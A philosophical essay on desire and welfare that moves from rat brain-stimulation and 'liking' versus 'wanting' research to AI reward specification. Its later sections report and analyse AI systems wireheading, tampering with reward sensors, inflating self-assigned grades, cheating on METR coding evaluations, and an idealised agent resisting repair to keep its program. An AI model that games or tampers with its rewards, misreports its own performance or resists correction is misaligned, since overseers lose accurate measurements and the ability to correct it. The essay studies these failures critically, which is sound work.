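To measure "liking" without "wanting", experimenters squirt sugar water into a rat's mouth. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get it, so its willingness to work can't affect the result. A rat that likes the taste sticks out its tongue rhythmically, as *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* explains. If dopamine produced the pleasure, interfering with dopamine should weaken this reaction, but *On the physiology of jouissance* summarises research showing that it doesn't. It adds that boosting dopamine isn't enough to make people feel pleasure.

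Tongue movements aren't reports of feelings, and Berridge allows that "liking" can be unconscious. But some human evidence supports the same conclusion. Berridge describes cocaine addicts who, under some conditions, worked for infusions of cocaine and chose them over salt water even when the dose was too low for them to feel anything. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave people a drug that blocks the brain's opioid receptors. The drug reduced the pleasure they got from erotic pictures. It also reduced activity in several brain regions when the pictures appeared, but not while people were waiting for them.

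The rats' pressing is therefore good evidence that they "wanted" the current, but poor evidence that they liked it. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* goes further and lists electrical brain stimulation among the things that were thought to cause pleasure but turned out not to. This is hard to reconcile with the reports of B-19 and the woman with the thalamic electrode, unless it means only that stimulation doesn't *generally* cause pleasure. Even so, stimulation may not have caused pleasure in most of the rats.

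### Why food is the object and the signal isn't

Even if a reward system drives all this, and even if desire consists in what that system does, it doesn't follow that the rat, or a person, ultimately wants the system to be active. If that were the ultimate desire, food would be a mediate object, wanted for setting off a signal in the brain, and the electrode would be a more efficient way to get the same thing.

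Timothy Schroeder developed a theory of that kind in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and defended it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). The three faces are motivation, pleasure and reward. Schroeder thinks motivation and pleasure are typical effects of desire, and that desire itself consists in reward. On this theory, to want something for its own sake is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward, which means that perceiving or thinking that it is so contributes to a signal that drives a certain kind of learning.

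A simple version of the learning goes as follows. Let *V* be the reward that the brain predicts from an action and *r* the reward that follows. The signal is the difference between them, and it corrects the prediction by some fraction *α*:

$$\delta = r - V, \qquad V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,\delta.$$

Suppose pressing a lever delivers food with *r* = 10, *V* starts at zero, and *α* is 0.1. The first signal is 10 and raises *V* to 1. The second is 9 and raises it to 1.9. Eventually *V* approaches 10 and the signal fades, because the food is no better than predicted.

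In this process, *r* depends on the animal's registering that it has *food*, which is why the animal wants food. The signal is part of what makes food a reward for the animal, but the animal needn't represent the signal, and most people who want food don't know the signal exists. Similarly, a smoke alarm detects smoke, not the siren that sounds when its sensor registers smoke.

Dave, who is lonely, wants company for its own sake if his reward system responds to his being with other people. An electrode that produced the reward signal directly would leave him as lonely as before. It would have even less to do with the world than the experience machine, which would at least make him think he had friends.

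We can also see how an electrode could drive behaviour without giving the animal anything it wants. Suppose that the current forces the signal to be 10 every time, whatever the brain predicts. *V* then rises by 1 with each press and reaches 100 after a hundred presses. The rat becomes increasingly disposed to press, although the hundredth press brings nothing better than the first. Real rats don't quite fit this, since Olds found that most of them kept to a steady rate for as long as he tested them. A physical limit on pressing speed might explain this for the fastest rats, but not for one with an electrode below the septal area, which held steady at only about 750 presses an hour. So something that the simple version leaves out must limit the process.

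The reward theory allows that someone could want the current for its own sake. If B-19's reward system came to respond to the thought of pressing the button, as the miser's presumably does to the thought of money, then pressing it was one of his ultimate desires. A neuroscientist could even come to want the signal. But these would be further desires that particular people happened to acquire, and we couldn't infer them from the fact that everyone's desires involve a reward system.

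Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, count the idea that the reward system is the key to understanding desire among the "dogmas" of the subject. It seems possible to imagine a being that can't learn from rewards but still longs for peace and works for it. Schroeder could answer that we are imagining the usual effects of desire without the thing that causes them in us. Whether that is a good answer depends on whether desire has a hidden nature, as water turned out to have, or lacks one, as chairs do.

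### The radio man's errand

According to Lauria and Deonna, most philosophers since Hume have instead held that desire is essentially a motivational state. In their example, wanting to listen to a symphony is just being inclined to listen to it. Quinn's man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees would then have a desire to do so, and the simple theory of welfare would imply that he benefits slightly from each radio he turns on.

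Quinn's own argument was about reasons. He couldn't see how this "bizarre functional state" gave him any reason to turn on a radio, even one within easy reach. Heathwood turns this into an argument about welfare by adding that we always have some reason to do what benefits us. If the man has no reason to turn on the radios, doing so can't benefit him.

A defender of the motivational view might say that the man's state is too crude to be a desire. He turns on radios that he sees are off, which seems more like a reflex than a project. We could test this with a task like Olds's maze. If the man wouldn't learn the way to a shop full of radios that are off, and get there faster each day, we can deny that he wants them on. The reward theory might also imply that he has no desire, depending on whether his reward system responds to a playing radio, which Quinn doesn't tell us.

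But suppose he does cross town to the shop, and would even walk over an electrified grid to get in. He then looks much more like someone with a desire. Still, if he doesn't care about the sound, isn't curious and feels no satisfaction when he finishes, his persistence only makes his life more tiring. Hedonism explains this just as well as Heathwood's requirement of genuine attraction does.

How hard someone would work for a thing can also be a bad guide to how much it benefits her. In an example Heathwood borrows from Fred Feldman, Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears a visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. Lois agrees, and comes to want not to be eaten by one. She would pay more to satisfy this desire than almost any other she has that day, and it is certain to be satisfied. Yet her day is no better than if she hadn't overheard the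 remark.

This matters for the rats because foot shocks measure desire in this way. Olds concluded that in some cases the drive for stimulation was at least twice as strong as a day's hunger. Suppose a hungry rat must choose between current, which it desires with intensity 10, and food, which it desires with intensity 5. On the simple formula, it scores 10 − 5 = 5 at the pedal and 5 − 10 = −5 at the food bowl. If the rat's drive for the current is like the drive of Quinn's man to turn on radios, the 10 shouldn't count, and the rat at the pedal has only an unsatisfied desire for food.

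### Which of these states is good for the creature?

Experiments can help settle whether the current *is* like that for the rat. Researchers can block dopamine or opioids and see how this affects the pressing and the tongue movements. In principle, they could find that a particular rat "wants" the current intensely but doesn't "like" it at all. A hedonist would then say that the current does the rat no good in itself, while someone who counts every disposition to pursue things would say that it does the rat a great deal of good. More evidence about the rat's brain wouldn't settle this disagreement, because they would already agree about what happens there.

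Heathwood's theory is harder to apply, because it isn't obvious which of Berridge's processes corresponds to genuine attraction. "Wanting" motivates us as attraction does, but an addict can be motivated this way without any enthusiasm. "Liking" is warmer, but it is a reaction to something one already has, and we can be attracted to things we have never had. If attraction combines the two, a rat that tastes sugar while its dopamine is blocked might have only half of what the theory requires, "liking" without "wanting". We could learn from the experiments that the rat was in this condition, but not whether the sugar was good for it.

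The woman with the thalamic electrode wanted the stimulator but also wanted limits on it, so it isn't clear which wish to go by. A desire theorist who counts only ultimate desires can't simply weigh one wish against the other, since the woman probably wanted the limits for the sake of her health and her family. The theory should weigh her health and family against the stimulation, along with the two years of anxiety attacks and near-total inactivity that Portenoy and colleagues report. By that measure, she was right to ask for limits, even if she enjoyed the current every time she turned the dial.

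## Artificial agents that can change their own reward signal

The woman with the thalamic electrode tampered with her stimulator to make it stronger. An artificial agent might do something similar if it could change the signal its designers use to train it. Suppose a designer wants a program that wins at chess. She can't write down the right move for every position, so she uses *reinforcement learning*. The program tries moves, receives a number called the *reward* after each game, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did before a high reward. Deciding what earns a reward is called *reward specification*. The designer might give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

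The reward is a mediate object of the designer's desire. She wants the program to win, and she wants high rewards only as a sign of winning, much as a patient wants clear test results only as a sign of health. But the training procedure adjusts the program to get higher rewards, whether or not they come from winning.

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, quotes a textbook in which Sutton and Barto write that "rewards are in a sense primary", while values, which are predictions of reward, are secondary because the only purpose of estimating them is to get more reward. The agent therefore calculates how to maximise a number that its designer treats only as a sign of something else. Roff compares such an agent to a utilitarian who judges each act by the pleasure it produces. The comparison describes the calculation fairly, but an agent can maximise a number without feeling pleasure, as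 a chess program does.

### Gaming a score and tampering with it

Suppose the father with the report card offers his son £10 for every A. The son could study harder. He could also switch to the easiest subjects and earn real A's while learning very little, or print his own report card. Switching subjects exploits a badly chosen measure, while printing the card interferes with the measurement itself. When an artificial agent interferes with its reward signal in this way, researchers call it *wireheading*.

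*Reward hacking* is a broader term than wireheading and means getting a high score without doing what the designer intended. Anthropic, an AI company, also uses the term "specification gaming" for when a model satisfies the letter of its training but not the spirit. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) mentions a robot whose designer wants it to explore and rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon learns to drive in circles. Its sensors correctly report that it is moving and hitting nothing, so this isn't wireheading. It would be wireheading if the robot stood still and changed its sensors to report movement.

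In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) treat wireheading as a kind of reward hacking, but distinguish it from other kinds because the remedies differ. The designer could stop the robot from circling by rewarding it only for reaching new places. This wouldn't stop it from altering its sensors to register new places, so she would also have to keep the reward signal out of its control.

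Some cases are hard to classify. Africa and Ting describe a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. They list this under reward hacking, and the gripper did not tamper with the camera. But it changed the camera's picture instead of picking up the object, which makes it similar to the friend who altered the patient's report.

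### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau ask what would happen if an agent could edit its own observations. They imagine a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program *d* for the box to run. The environment produces an observation $o^e$, the box applies the program to it, and the agent receives only the result:

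$$o = d(o^e).$$

At the start, the box passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau then consider four agents that differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Total reward over a fixed number of future steps | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Getting observations that meet a goal, as early as possible | Produces the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
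| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Produces observations that are easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much its observations tell it about the environment | Doesn't use it consistently |

The goal-seeking agent uses the box because Ring and Orseau define its goal entirely by its observations rather than by the state of the world. If the goal is to see a winning position on a chessboard, seeing a picture of one satisfies it.

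The reinforcement-learning agent needs to change only the reward, so it can still observe everything else accurately. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their other observations too, which makes them more like Lena in her tank. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box because it would see only what it had programmed the box to show and learn nothing about the environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers would expect.

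Suppose that the reinforcement-learning chess program wins 60% of its games if it plays properly. It could instead spend the game trying to alter its reward sensor. If this works, the sensor reports a win and the program gets 1. If it fails, the program loses the game and gets 0. The expected reward is 0.6 for playing and *p* for tampering, where *p* is the probability that the attempt works. So the program gets more expected reward by tampering if *p* is above 0.6.

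Ring and Orseau's own threshold is more cautious because they assume that an honest agent might get the full reward of 1 if there is no box. Let *P* be the probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward for honest work when it does. Using the box is worth at least *P*, while honest work is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

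The threshold is about 71% when the average honest reward is 0.6 and about 91% when it is 0.9, so an agent that is better at its job has to be surer that the box exists. But the threshold stays below 100% unless honest work is already perfect, and Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach it. They call their reasoning "arguments" rather than proofs, and their agents are idealised learners that may be impossible to run on a real computer.

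An agent with full control of its reward can still lose that control. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the only program that can replace the agent's own is a "simpleton" that never sets the reward to 1. The best reinforcement-learning agent then acts exactly like an agent that tries only to keep its program intact. Unlike Lena, who is harmless in her tank, such an agent might have reason to resist anyone who tried to repair it.

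### Utility over the state of the world

A designer could avoid these results by building an agent that cares about chess games rather than reports of chess games. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, develops this idea from an observation about himself. His dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are in the kitchen, resting and reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness and judges it by his mental model of the house rather than by what he can see. He would avoid a delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were, but he doesn't mind watching a film, because he knows it is make-believe and doesn't use it to update his beliefs about them.

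In Hibbard's proposal, the agent first uses its past actions and observations to build a model of its environment. It then calculates utility from the state of the environment in that model, so its observations serve only as evidence about the environment.

Hibbard illustrates this with a simple environment made of three on/off variables. They follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that it breaks. The agent can observe two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly matches the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite its own observations. If it does, it will no longer notice the breaks, so its estimates of the third variable will get worse. With no information at all, it would match the variable only half the time. Hibbard proves that the agent won't use the delusion box.

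In this example, the agent values accurate observations as a means. Hibbard points out that if the pattern never broke, an agent that had learned it would have no further use for accurate observations. It would then have no particular reason to avoid the box, but no reason to use it either.

Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and doesn't prove that a broad class of agents will avoid delusion. His proposal also requires the designer to describe what she wants before the agent has built its model. If she defines utility as 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent must later find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and his health. The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself. It reasonably treats this as a much simpler failure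 than wireheading, but an agent that cares about the right thing can still do terrible damage if its model is wrong.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple formal version of the argument. They divide the state of the world *s* into an inner state $\check s$ and a delusion *d*. In the chess example, the inner state includes the board, and the delusion is whatever the sensor does to the reward before the agent receives it. A reinforcement-learning agent and a utility agent value an action *a* as follows:

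$$V_{\text{RL}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r, \qquad V_u(a) = \sum_s B(s\mid a)\,u(s).$$

*B* stands for the agent's own probabilities, *r* for the reward and *u* for the utility function. Only the first formula includes the reward. The table applies both formulas to the chess program, assuming that an attempt to alter the sensor works 90% of the time.

| | Play the game | Alter the sensor |
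|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.6 | 0 |
| Expected reward | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility, if only the board counts | 0.6 | 0 |

Everitt and Hutter's theorem is that if utility depends only on the inner state, then

$$V_u(a) = \sum_{\check s} B(\check s\mid a)\,u(\check s).$$

The proof takes one step. States that differ only in the delusion have the same utility, so we can add up their probabilities, and the delusion drops out of the calculation. An agent of this kind gains nothing by altering its sensor, because that doesn't change the position on the board.

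The theorem assumes that the state of the world can be separated into a delusion and everything else, and that the utility function ignores the delusion. Someone also has to write that function, which is hard if the aim is vague, such as making people happy, or if the agent represents the world in a neural network that its designers can't interpret. Everitt and Hutter consider only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Because *B* contains the agent's own beliefs, the theorem does not protect the agent from false beliefs, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

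It also covers only *direct* wireheading. An agent that has to learn its utility function from rewards might instead manipulate the evidence about what that function is. In one of their examples, a chess agent thinks it two-thirds likely that it should avoid losing and one-third likely that it should try to lose. Losing has a utility of −1 in the first case and 1 in the second, and a neutral result has a utility of 0 in both. By the agent's present beliefs, losing has an expected utility of −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so it should prefer the neutral result. But if it loses and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1, the evidence will imply that it should have tried to lose. If the agent evaluates actions by what it will believe afterwards, it will therefore assign this plan a utility of 1.

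This is closer to Faith's pill than to the experience machine, because the agent succeeds by changing its standard of success. Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions after which the agent expects the rewards that its current beliefs about the utility function would predict. With this restriction, losing is worth −1/3 again. They tested the remedy in a simulated environment with 20 states. The ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state in which a delusion gave it the highest possible reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states without a delusion.

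### When the signal is part of the world

Making utility depend on the state of the world isn't enough by itself, as Everitt and Hutter show with another example. Let *u′* be a function that gives 1 when the agent has won at chess and 0 otherwise, and define the agent's utility as

$$u(s) = d_s\big(u'(s)\big).$$

One possible utility function is the reward as the sensor reports it. This is a valid function of the state of the world, because the sensor is a physical object and its output is part of that state. But it depends on the wrong part of the world, so an agent that maximises it will fix the sensor's output at 1 and ignore the board.

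Viktor, who wants only experiences, is a similar case. Experiences are states of affairs too, and the ones he wants really occur in Nozick's machine. In a related comparison, Everitt and Hutter remark that a reinforcement-learning agent would enter the experience machine and a utility agent would not. By their own example, though, some utility agents would enter too.

Viktor differs from the chess agent because nobody built him to write novels. His own desires are the only ones at stake, and in the tank he gets everything he ultimately wants. The chess agent gets its reward without winning games, which is what its designer wanted it to do. If she had only ever wanted a sensor that reads 1, she would have no complaint. So when we call wireheading a failure, we are judging it by her ultimate desire. On a desire theory, whether it is bad for the agent itself depends on whether the agent has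 desires and what it desires.

### Models that grade their own work

Developers increasingly use language models to judge their own output during training, which could give a model some control over its reward. Africa and Ting tested this with two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Africa and Ting trained them for 500 rounds under each of these conditions:

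| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What is the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score; the model's grade has no effect |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The model gets the same instructions in the honest and selfgrade conditions. If it grades itself higher in the selfgrade condition, this is presumably because its grade has become its reward.

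In the selfgrade condition, where Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward for summarising articles rose to about 0.95 while the external score was only about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average self-assigned grade minus the average external score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition. In the honest condition, inflation was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic.

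The 0.55 figure may exaggerate how far the models overrated their summaries. The external score was ROUGE, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can get a low score. A model that gave such a summary 0.7 might not be far wrong. But this problem affects both conditions, so it doesn't explain why inflation was 0.37 higher when the grade was the reward.

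Africa and Ting also prove that, under certain assumptions, tampering always earns more reward than honest work. An agent that can always get a reward of 1 by tampering gives up at least 1 − *r* whenever it does the task instead, where *r* is the most it can expect from honest work. If *r* = 0.2, it gives up at least 0.8 on each honest attempt. In the experiment, though, a model could give a good answer and also award itself full marks, so it had nothing to gain by answering badly. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic while still getting about 75% of the answers right. Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks, perhaps because its reward no longer depended on them.

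Africa and Ting caution that larger models might resist this kind of inflation, or might do it less obviously. *Rubric Curriculum RL (2026)* describes a related problem in a model that learned to write stories from its own verification signal. After this training, stray non-English tokens appeared in the stories and the model repeated itself more, with its repetition score rising from 11.5 to 13.6. This looks more like gaming a weak judge than like wireheading, since the stories still had to pass a check.

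### Tampering when it doesn't pay

In Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent tampers because that is the best way to get reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) found that tampering can ruin an agent's performance even when doing the task would earn more. Metoyer trained agents in small grid worlds where they had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Besides a reward for reaching the goal, each agent had three "needs", for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and slowly grew. When the agent reduced a need, it got a reward equal to the fall in the sum of the squared needs.

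Some of the agents could also press a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start gives a reward of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Later presses add nothing overall, because each only returns the reward the agent lost as its needs grew back. If every need has risen to 0.1, for example, the agent has lost 3 × 0.1² = 0.03, and pressing the button returns that amount. So an agent that never reaches the goal can get at most 0.75 in total.

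An agent that reaches the goal quickly gets a reward of nearly 1, or about 0.98 for a typical shortest route of 17 steps with a time limit of 640. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each grid world and found that every layout had a route to the goal with a total reward above 0.75. The best agent would press the button once or twice and then finish the task.

The trained agents did not do this. With the button, they learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In another grid world, they learned it in none of 20 runs with the button and all 20 without it. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, they learned the task every time. Having needs and a button to reset them could also be worse than having no needs. Under one setting, agents trained on the goal alone learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for agents with needs they could reset.

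These results come from one learning algorithm in two simple environments, and Metoyer reports that 9 of the study's 23 hypotheses failed. They still show that we can't infer from an agent's tampering that its reward favours giving up the task. It is doubtful that these agents were even pursuing the button, because their choices stayed close to random, and an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it about once in seven steps. Olds's rats, by contrast, learned a maze and crossed an electrified grid to reach their pedal.

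### How long a task can it do?

A score is a mediate object for someone who tests a model as well as someone who trains it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wanted to know how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. It measures this with a "50% time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people two hours. *eWeek's METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules (2026)* explains that the horizon isn't how long the model can keep running.

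METR found that GPT-5.6 cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks, and METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Figures in R&D World show that the estimate depended heavily on whether such attempts were counted as failures.

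| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with something it didn't do. Leaving these attempts out avoids both mistakes but removes the data from several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR's score no longer measured what METR wanted to know, as with the father whose clerk typed the wrong grades.

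### Does the system want its score?

A model that cheats on a test or awards itself full marks doesn't necessarily want a high score for its own sake, because training can shape what a system does without making it want the reward. On Schroeder's theory, an animal wants food, not the reward signal in its brain. Similarly, Africa and Ting's training may only have made their models more likely to write high numbers after their answers. The models could do this without caring about reward, just as Quinn's man turns on radios without caring about radios.

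In the honest condition, the models gave their summaries grades much higher than the external score, even though these grades had no effect on the reward. A high grade can therefore come from judging quality poorly or from using a scale that doesn't match the external one.

Even a model that seeks reward may seek it only as a means. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might do so to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes that its developers would make if it scored badly. These two models could behave identically during training.

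The rough test for mediate desires suggests how to tell them apart, at least in principle. We would change what the model believes about its grade and see whether the model still inflates the grade. In one version, we would convince the model that the grade no longer determines its reward. In another, we would convince it that the grade still determines its reward, but that the reward doesn't affect whether anybody modifies the model.

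| Why the model inflates its grade | The grade no longer determines the reward | The reward no longer affects modification |
|---|---|---|
| Training made it a habit | Continues | Continues |
| It wants reward for its own sake | Stops | Continues |
| It wants reward to avoid modification | Stops | Stops |

This test would be hard to carry out. A model may not believe what we tell it, and if it suspects a test, it may behave the way it thinks we want. It might also have more than one of these reasons. But without such evidence, the inflated grades don't favour the second row over the others.

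### The Valentine's Day party

Whether such a system has desires depends partly on what desires are. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that most theories of desire imply that some existing AI systems have desires. They focus on *language agents*, which combine a language model with a program that stores the agent's goals, observations and plans as sentences. The program gives the relevant sentences to the model, which uses them to choose the agent's next action.

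Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town of language agents. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into its plans. On the view that wanting something is being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, this agent seems to have wanted a party. We would also find it hard to make sense of its conversations without mentioning the party. Other philosophers require a desire to be an inner representation that has a meaning and causes behaviour. The agent meets this requirement too, because the sentence about the party was in its memory and influenced what it did.

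Combined with the desire theory of welfare, this implies that the agent's life went better when it got its party. One objection draws on Heathwood's view that satisfying a desire benefits someone only if she is genuinely attracted to its object. A disposition to organise parties doesn't show that a party has any appeal for the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction might depend only on how a disposition to act arises. An agent would be genuinely attracted to an action if it reasoned its way to that action from its basic goals, but not if it acted from compulsion or rote habit.

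This handles the addict and the man with the radios quite well, but it seems to get Gosling's visit wrong. Gosling didn't visit his depressed acquaintance out of compulsion or habit, yet the visit had no appeal for him. The smoker also reasoned from a basic goal and still found abstaining grim. So an agent could meet Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's condition without being attracted to anything in Heathwood's sense. One could reject Heathwood's requirement instead, but then Quinn's man may benefit from every radio he turns on.

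If the Smallville agent wanted anything, it was presumably the party and not a high score, since its goal came from a sentence in its description and nobody rewarded it for the party. We could still give it a false memory that the party had taken place and everyone had enjoyed it. The agent would then probably stop planning, but on the usual definition its desire would not have been satisfied, because there would have been no party.
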